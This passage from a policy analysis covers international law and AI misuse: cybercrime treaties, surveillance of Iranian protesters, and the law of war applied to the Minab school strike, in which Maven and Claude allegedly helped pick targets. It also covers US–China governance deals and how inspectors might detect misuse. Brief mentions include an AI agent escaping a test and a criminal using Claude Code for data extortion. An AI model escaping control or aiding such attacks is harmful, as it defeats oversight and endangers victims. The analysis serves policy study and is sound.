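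The treaty has two safeguards. One clause rules out interpreting it as permission to suppress human rights, and another lets a government refuse a request for help if it has good reason to think the request targets someone for their political opinions. Iran forced a vote on deleting the first clause and lost. The safeguards should protect an exile whose host country wants to apply them, but they are no use when two repressive governments help each other, although those governments could do that without a treaty.

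### Protesters and the covenant on civil rights

More than 170 states have joined the UN's 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They may not arrest people arbitrarily or interfere arbitrarily with their privacy, and they must respect free expression and peaceful assembly. The covenant has no general exemption for national security, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act. A government may restrict a protest for security reasons, but only under a law and only as far as necessary. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, it may suspend some rights, including privacy and assembly, if it tells the covenant's other parties which ones and why.

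An interior ministry that used a model to find and arrest the organisers of a peaceful protest would almost certainly break these rules, even if the country's parliament had approved the system. The Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who oversee the covenant, wrote in 2020 that facial recognition can violate protesters' privacy even in a public place.

The committee can do little about a violation, because it can't fine anyone or order a prisoner's release. It questions each government about its record every few years and publishes recommendations. It can also rule on complaints from individuals who have tried their national courts, but only against the 115 or so states that have accepted an optional protocol. The United States, Britain, China and Iran have not. The committee calls its rulings "views" and expects governments to respect them in good faith, but many governments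 treat them as advice. It has no role in mainland China, because China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it.

Iran, which did ratify, is a well-documented example of AI-assisted surveillance. After the protests of 2022, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected governments, set up a fact-finding mission and renewed its mandate in 2024 and 2025, according to the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2025). The mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university and flown drones over public places to catch women who broke the compulsory headscarf rules. Police and approved members of the public could also use an app called Nazer to report the number plate of a car with an unveiled woman inside. The owner then received a warning by text message. The app relies on informers rather than AI, but it supplies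 information to the same surveillance system.

The mission's investigators could not enter Iran, so they worked from interviews, documents and images. Their report did not stop the government from crushing the mass protests that began nine months later, on 28 December 2025. In September 2026 the mission found that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children, and had arbitrarily detained tens of thousands (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). It concluded that many of the violations were crimes against humanity. That conclusion is based on killings, torture and imprisonment, and would hold whether or not AI helped the police find their victims.

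Investigations like this can still help later prosecutions. In 2022 a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer who had moved to Germany to life in prison for crimes against humanity committed in Damascus. An Iranian official who travels abroad could face a similar trial, and the mission's evidence might help to convict him.

Whether anyone investigates alleged violations depends partly on the accused government's allies. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where police used a data platform to flag Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation. The Human Rights Council then voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

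### What an army must check

The law of war comes mainly from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian buildings from military ones, and may attack only fighters and military targets. They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

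The duty to take precautions matters most when a model proposes targets. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. The duty falls on people, so an officer can't escape it by blaming the computer. But "feasible" is flexible, and the protocol does not specify how long an officer must look at a proposed target, how recent the intelligence must be, or whether the officer must know why the model chose it.

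Parties to the protocol must also review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, but they don't have to publish the results. Governments disagree about whether the duty extends to software that only recommends targets, which isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. A review can go out of date quickly, because a supplier may replace the model behind a targeting system several times a year.

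The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Additional Protocol, but many of its rules also bind states that haven't ratified it. These rules are customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as a legal duty. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) considers all three countries bound by the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects.

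The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try individuals for war crimes. Roughly 120 states belong to it, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran do not. The ICC normally has jurisdiction only if the suspect is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The UN Security Council can refer other cases if no permanent member vetoes the referral, and a non-member can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration.

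Supporters of military AI say that better information will help armies comply with these rules. Palantir, the American company behind the US military's Maven targeting system, has recently made civilian protection central to its message, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). So far there is little evidence that AI helps in this way. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm. Recorded civilian harm rose, but that alone doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

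### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Orenstein (2026). The UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts range from 156 to 168. The school stood just inside the edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

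The mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States was firing in that war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

AI's role in the strike is less certain. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their allegations. They alleged that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists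 in preventing civilian harm allegedly never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and a reduced role for their team. Maven also reportedly cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or launched the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a person made the final decision. Palantir denies that its Maven software was to blame, saying there is no evidence of fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The denial and Bloomberg's account could both be true, because software that works correctly can still recommend the wrong building if its records are old.

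Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer that supplies its model to an army may therefore be unable to tell an investigator how the army used it.

Nobody has shown that anyone meant to hit the school in Minab, so the case may not be misuse in the strict sense of deliberate harm. But it shows how an army can kill civilians with AI that works as instructed, and how hard it is for outsiders to find out what happened.

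### Was it a war crime?

A school next to a military base is still a civilian building unless the army uses it. Assuming the Guard Corps was not using this one, Boothby thinks the attack broke the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects. He treats whether anyone committed a war crime as a separate question.

The difference is largely about what the attackers knew. *Education under attack during conflict* (Irish Centre for Human Rights, 2026) explains that the ICC's founding treaty makes it a war crime to attack educational buildings "intentionally". An officer who believed the school was a barracks because a database listed it as one did not intend to attack a school. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a different war crime, launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is enough to justify a criminal investigation,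 but not a conviction.

Even lawyers critical of the war have faulted the mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but could have said more to make its case convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the legal analysis of the strike, but says that American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict.

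The disagreement matters beyond Minab. If armies act on recommendations that nobody has time to check, more civilians may die through unintended errors, and criminal law based on intent will not cover many of those deaths. The ICC's treaty doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so ICC prosecutors would have to show that the attackers meant to hit civilians or knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

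### Who could investigate?

Several bodies had some power to investigate what happened at Minab, but those with the best access to the evidence were part of the government under suspicion.

| Body | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| US military | Question its own staff and read the targeting records | Opened an inquiry in March; had published no findings by late November |
| US Congress | Demand documents and hold hearings | Representative Jason Crow asked for the findings' release date by 26 October |
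| UN fact-finding mission | Ask for information, but not compel anyone to give it | Wrote to Washington three times and got no reply |
| Iran | Investigate crimes on its own territory, without access to American records | Counted the dead and blamed the United States and Israel |
| International Criminal Court | Issue arrest warrants, if it had jurisdiction | Had none unless Iran accepted it or the Security Council referred the case |

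The Pentagon put a general from outside Central Command in charge of its inquiry into the Minab school strike. The Secretary of War presented this as a step towards greater independence, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University site that also called for an independent investigation. By the summer, investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

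The Human Rights Council also held an urgent debate on the strike, where the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for accountability (OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*). The council cannot force a government to provide it.

Iran could accept the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. The court could then investigate American officers, but also the Iranian officials whom the same UN mission accuses of crimes against humanity, so Iran's leaders have a strong reason not to accept its jurisdiction.

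### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most ambitious attempt to add to the law of war concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulating the others by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate.

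The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to turn the discussion into negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting work on a rulebook. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states favoured new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Secretary-General Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

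The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. After an all-night session, the conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, but the parties did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners saw the outcome as two more years of delay.

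Accounts differ on who prevented formal negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked them, while Jurist blames opposition from both Russia and the United States in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, but that the United States also wanted fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

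In 1995 the parties to the same treaty banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas armies in Ukraine and elsewhere already see autonomy as a way to keep drones flying when the enemy jams their radio links.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could also negotiate elsewhere. When consensus talks on landmines produced too little in 1996, Canada and other governments wrote their own treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines the following year. The treaty helped to reduce the use and trade of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably face the same pressure.

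Even a strong treaty of this kind would not have covered Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person approved the strike. The talks deal with weapons that attack without such approval. An officer who approves a model's recommendations in seconds may add little judgement of his own, but his approval keeps the system outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a wider scope, but their texts are voluntary. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" covering AI that supports human decisions as well as autonomous weapons. China did not endorse it. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about three weeks before the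 Minab strike. Only 35 of the 85 countries present backed its final text, and the United States and China were not among them.

### Missing rules or missing enforcement?

In all three cases, the gap is mostly in enforcement. Nearly every country already outlaws attacks on hospital computers, and the gangs that escape justice mostly do so because a government won't hand them over. Iran had agreed to respect privacy and peaceful assembly fifty years before the latest crackdown. The rule against attacking a school was clear to everyone involved in Minab. A new treaty that only banned the same acts when committed with AI would not help the victims.

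The rules have some gaps. The cybercrime treaties impose no duty of care on a developer whose model a gang uses, and hardly any law outside the EU and a few American states fills that gap for the most capable models. The law of war leaves open how carefully an officer must check a target that software has recommended. More precise duties to check targets would help honest armies and make it harder for careless ones to claim they had done everything feasible.

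Enforcement also sometimes fails because rules about evidence are missing. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but the law sets no deadline and doesn't require them to publish what they find. The Pentagon probably knows by now whether Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target, but international law doesn't oblige it to tell anyone. No treaty in force requires an army to record what a model recommended and how long a person spent checking it, or requires a ministry to tell a detained protester that a model identified her. Governments that want secrecy would resist such duties, and a UN mission still couldn't make an army open its archive, but a parliament or a national court could use the records.

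## Would the United States and China accept limits set by others?

A duty to record what a model recommended, or to share evidence of misuse, would matter most in the United States and China. American companies make the best frontier models and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. A treaty without these two countries would not cover most of the developers whose models a gang, a ministry or an army is likely to use. The EU can put pressure on those companies through its market, but it has no similar leverage over their governments.

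Both countries have accepted outside limits when they expected to gain from them. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it and the United States brought cases against each other there and often changed their policies when they lost. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. Whether either country has ratified a treaty does not reliably show how it will behave. The United States never ratified the main treaty on the law of the sea but follows most of its rules. China ratified it but rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

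The current American president doesn't want a binding AI treaty, and a president who did would normally also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Washington's objections

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has rejected global governance of AI in at least three speeches in a year. At the Security Council in September 2025, he said that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to Axios (2025). He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, hours before the United States endorsed the summit's declaration.

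Kratsios gave his third speech at the Council's briefing on AI safety in September 2026. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, summarised it in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Kratsios said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. He saw no reason to pause AI development or restrict it through new global structures, and thought each country should write its own rules and learn to understand and use AI.

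One reason the administration has given is that international rules would slow the technology down. In New Delhi, Kratsios said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Another reason is competition. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The administration also distrusts the bodies that would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

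That last complaint is about misuse by governments, and anyone who wants the UN to set standards should answer it. Bureaucracy is a reasonable objection to licensing every frontier model, but a much weaker one to a narrow rule, such as a duty to preserve evidence after an attack on a hospital.

Kratsios also used to doubt that the danger was serious. In his 2025 Council speech, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The US government has since acted as if at least some severe risks were real, though it has kept control of the response.

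### Company promises and deals between states

On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios spoke, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

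The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors are due to be hired.

Outside auditors improve on the Seoul commitments, under which companies mostly described their own safeguards. But foreign governments have no say in the accord, even if criminals use an American model to attack their hospitals. A future president could also abandon it without asking Congress or any other country.

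The US government is willing to work with other governments on particular threats. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that officials were talking to allies about coordinating responses to some national security threats, although the administration opposed frameworks written by international bodies (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). This position leaves room for joint action against a ransomware gang, for example, but very little for an outside body that might examine how the Pentagon chooses targets.

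### Chip controls

The United States already enforces one limit on AI beyond its borders. Since October 2022, its Commerce Department has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology. Anyone who deliberately violates the controls risks up to 20 years in prison.

Chinese companies legally avoided the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury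 Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them as their country tried to build its own chips.

No treaty body can impose a long delay on an unwilling AI developer, but losing access to chips might. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times.

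However, chip controls limit how much computing power a country has but do little to limit how it uses that power. Running a finished surveillance model takes far less computing than training a frontier one, so an interior ministry could manage with older or Chinese-made chips. The controls also don't restrict American police or soldiers. Other countries can't rely on them as a safeguard, because Washington can relax them in exchange for money. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed that summer to allow them again, and in December approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue.

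### What China supports, and what it refuses

China's public position is nearly the opposite of Washington's. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether talks between the two powers would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" and would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

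The fullest early statement of this policy is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023. It called for cooperation to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and supported discussing a new institution within the UN. It also opposed exclusive groups and barriers that hold back other countries' AI. It did not name American chip controls, but the description fits them fairly well. Universal rules of this kind would suit China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly.

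The initiative puts heavy weight on national sovereignty, and China's law shows why that matters for misuse. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, a crime that Chinese courts have applied to peaceful critics. If China and the United States agreed to fight "misuse", an interior ministry looking for protest organisers could argue that they were misusing AI.

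China has also turned down particular limits. It endorsed neither of the last two international statements on military AI, in Seoul and A Coruña. In 2022 it told the UN weapons talks that unacceptable autonomous weapons have five characteristics: they are lethal, work without any human control throughout a task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things people did not expect. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so a ban covering only weapons with all five characteristics would hardly affect the drones that armies are building.

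Like the United States, China wants to decide for itself who gets its technology. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but it exempts technology already released as open source and doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls wouldn't cover the two easiest ways for a foreign gang to use a Chinese model, downloading an open one or opening an account.

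### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

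Under the agreement, WAICO will promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and work through consultation. Xinhua does not report that WAICO has any power to make binding decisions, inspect developers or punish members. WAICO's aims amount to agreeing on principles and perhaps setting standards, which are among the weaker of the six powers. In Shanghai the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

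WAICO's founders make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, and the United States is not one of them. WAICO may not yet be able to operate, since such agreements usually need to be ratified as well as signed.

A poorer member is probably attracted more by access to models, training and technical help than by protection from misuse. If China provides these, its technical standards are likely to come with them. The United States is trying something similar with its July 2025 executive order on AI exports, which aims to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models, as CSIS explains. Each power would rather spread its own rules with its products than accept rules set by others.

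WAICO seems unlikely to restrain China, its host and most powerful member. Russia's membership also makes the organization an unlikely place to negotiate limits on autonomous drones.

### The incident channel

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that China called it the AI Dialogue, while the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November.

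On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). For the November dialogue, Bessent expected officials to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them. By 17 November, neither government had announced a date for separate talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no clear sign that separate talks took place by the end of the month.

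Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments have not said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

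The public statements don't mention misuse either. Bessent's wording could include it, since a gang that attacks a hospital with a Chinese model has caused an incident involving that model. But the channel is better suited to loss of control. A developer whose agent escapes from a test may be the first to know, and has a reason to warn the other country before it retaliates. When a gang runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may learn of the attack only from the news. Governments are also unlikely to use the channel to report their own misuse, such as police tracking protesters with AI.

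The dialogue began as part of trade negotiations, and the Treasury secretary has been its main American spokesman, although Dario Amodei advised the Security Council not to leave such risks to economic ministries.

A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel will be most valuable in a similar crisis, when either leader may be tempted to cut contact in protest.

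### A promise about military decisions

Bessent announced a second agreement on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. This would be much broader than President Biden and Xi's promise in November 2024 that people would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's statements differ on how broad the pledge is. In the same interview, he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Choosing one building to strike in a city already under attack would not count as launching a major operation. The pledge also would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab if an officer approved it. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump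 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Chinese foreign ministry gave a more cautious account of the meeting. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

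### Three ways forward

Governments that want limits on misuse could wait for the United States and China to reach a deal, start with a coalition of willing states, or hold out for universal rules. None of these approaches has produced a binding limit on how either country uses AI. The table shows what each could plausibly achieve in the three test cases.

| Route | A gang attacks a hospital abroad | A ministry suppresses its citizens | An army chooses targets |
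|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between the two powers | Early warnings and shared tests of models | Very little, since neither would inspect the other's police | A promise of human involvement, without checks |
| Coalition of willing states | Common duties for developers and faster sharing of evidence | Limits on members' police and on their exports of surveillance AI | Shared rules for members' own armies |
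| Universal rules | A duty on every state to act against gangs | More reporting, with governments judging one another | A treaty, if the main military powers allow one |

A deal between the two powers would be practical because their governments can give orders to most of the developers that matter. If they agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and on what a developer must do if the model fails, the agreement would cover nearly every frontier model. Bessent says the promise on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

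Such a deal would cover only what both governments dislike. They could agree about terrorists, but either would be foolish to expect the other to open its surveillance systems or targeting records. Other countries would also have no way to enforce it, and the relationship between the two governments is fragile. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade was fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs will test the recent improvement in relations. Bessent himself justifies the American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

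The Financial Action Task Force is a good precedent for the coalition route. The G7 group of rich democracies set it up in 1989, and its 16 original members wrote common standards against money laundering. In 2000 it began to publish a list of uncooperative countries, whose banks then found it harder to do business abroad. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards, though most of them had no part in writing the first version. An AI coalition could likewise require its members' developers to keep records of dangerous use, share evidence quickly after an attack, and refuse to sell surveillance systems to governments that abuse them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke in January 2026 of democracies cooperating on AI so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

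Britain, which has promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, may try to build something like this. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and normally decides by consensus, so it can't itself be a coalition of the willing. Britain could still use the year to seek a separate agreement among interested members.

The money-laundering standards spread because the United States and Europe belonged to the group and controlled the banks that everyone else needed. A coalition without the United States would control neither the leading developers nor most of the computing power. It would have large markets and might include the Netherlands, where ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is based. Threatening to withhold those machines from American suppliers would be an extraordinary step for countries that rely on the United States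 for their defence.

Supporters of universal rules can point out that criminals look for the country with the weakest law, so they could escape a rule with gaps by moving. There is also some evidence that the two powers can agree at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, with China among its co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution was binding, and both left out military uses.

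The US government has become less willing to accept outside limits since then. Universal rules also need the consent of the governments most likely to break them, which is why the weapons talks in November ended without a commitment to a treaty. China gives up little by favoring the UN while the United States refuses such rules, because nobody can find out which limits China would accept in a binding text.

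A coalition could start without waiting for the United States or China, and it is the only route likely to restrict what its own members' police and armies do. A deal between the United States and China could do more for the hospital, and sooner, if they agreed that the incident channel covers misuse. Trump and Xi can discuss that when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

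## Could inspectors detect misuse, and what do arms treaties show?

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping a promise about AI, and that requires something an inspector can see or measure. Nuclear inspectors can check uranium, plutonium and the large plants that process them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, since developers train frontier models on expensive chips from a handful of makers, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Counting chips is a good way to monitor some activities but a poor way to monitor others.

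### Training a model and using one

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act originally presumed systemic risk. A high-end chip might sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would complete about 3.1×10^21 operations, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they might draw 45 megawatts, enough for a sizeable town. The building, the power lines and the chip orders would all be hard to hide.

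Suppose a criminal uses the finished model. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and this model uses 2×10^11 operations for each. Processing a million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, takes 2×10^17 operations, while training the model took 500 million times as many. One chip could do the job in a little over eight minutes. Chips usually work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the job would take under 90 minutes. Several chips would have to share the work because a model this size doesn't fit in one chip's memory, but the total chip time would be about the same.

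A million tokens is plenty for a batch of fraudulent emails or a malicious program. An AI agent that spent days breaking into a hospital's computer systems might use 100 million, which would take one chip 14 hours, or about six days if it ran a tenth as efficiently.

Even mass surveillance would need few chips. If an interior ministry had the same model read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of ten million people, it would need about 60 chips running day and night, or about 600 at the lower efficiency. These would take up only a small part of an ordinary government data centre.

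Inspectors can detect a large training run by counting chips, but not an individual harmful use of a model. To find misuse, they need to know what people do with the model. The main proposals are to use providers' records, require incident reports, inspect data centres, and build chips that report their own workload.

### Providers' records and customer checks

A company that runs its model as an online service can best see how people misuse it. It can store users' requests and the model's replies, and search them for signs of an attack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and threaten to publish it. The company could describe how the criminal had used the model to decide which files to take and how much money to demand, which inspectors could not have learned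 by counting chips.

Customer checks can add a name to the record. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations that build on its models to provide a government identity document before using the most advanced ones. A gang can get round this with stolen papers or a front company, but the check makes its work harder and gives the police a lead.

The technology is already in use, but no international rule specifies which records providers must keep, for how long, and who may see them. Access is the most sensitive issue because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. If an international body had free access to those conversations, some of its member governments would be tempted to search them for protest organisers.

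Inspectors could be less intrusive by testing the provider's monitoring instead of inspecting its customers. They could send harmful requests from test accounts and check whether the company noticed and how it responded, without reading anyone else's conversations. This would show whether the company could catch a gang, but not whether a real gang had already gone undetected.

Records are little use to inspectors when the customer is a government that keeps them secret. A defence ministry can insist on running a model on its own computers, and Anthropic's chief executive didn't know what part Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. With an open-weight model, there may be no provider to keep records. If a gang rents chips to run one, the cloud company may know who is paying and for how many hours, but usually not what the model is writing.

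### Incident reports

Incident reports start from the harm, so they don't require anyone to monitor the model. EU law already requires most hospitals to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant cyberattack. If many countries shared such warnings, investigators could notice that the same method had worked in three of them and alert the rest. The risk to privacy is fairly small once the hospital removes patients' details. The risk to reputation can be larger, since a hospital may fear lawsuits and a developer may not want to reveal a flaw in its safeguards.

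This method needs no new technology. But governments have no agreed definition of an AI incident, and victims often can't tell whether they have suffered one, because malicious code looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. That weakness matters less for open-weight models than it seems, because a hospital will notice that its records are locked even if nobody ever identifies the model the gang used.

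Incident reporting is close to useless against governments, which would have to report themselves.

### Inspecting data centres

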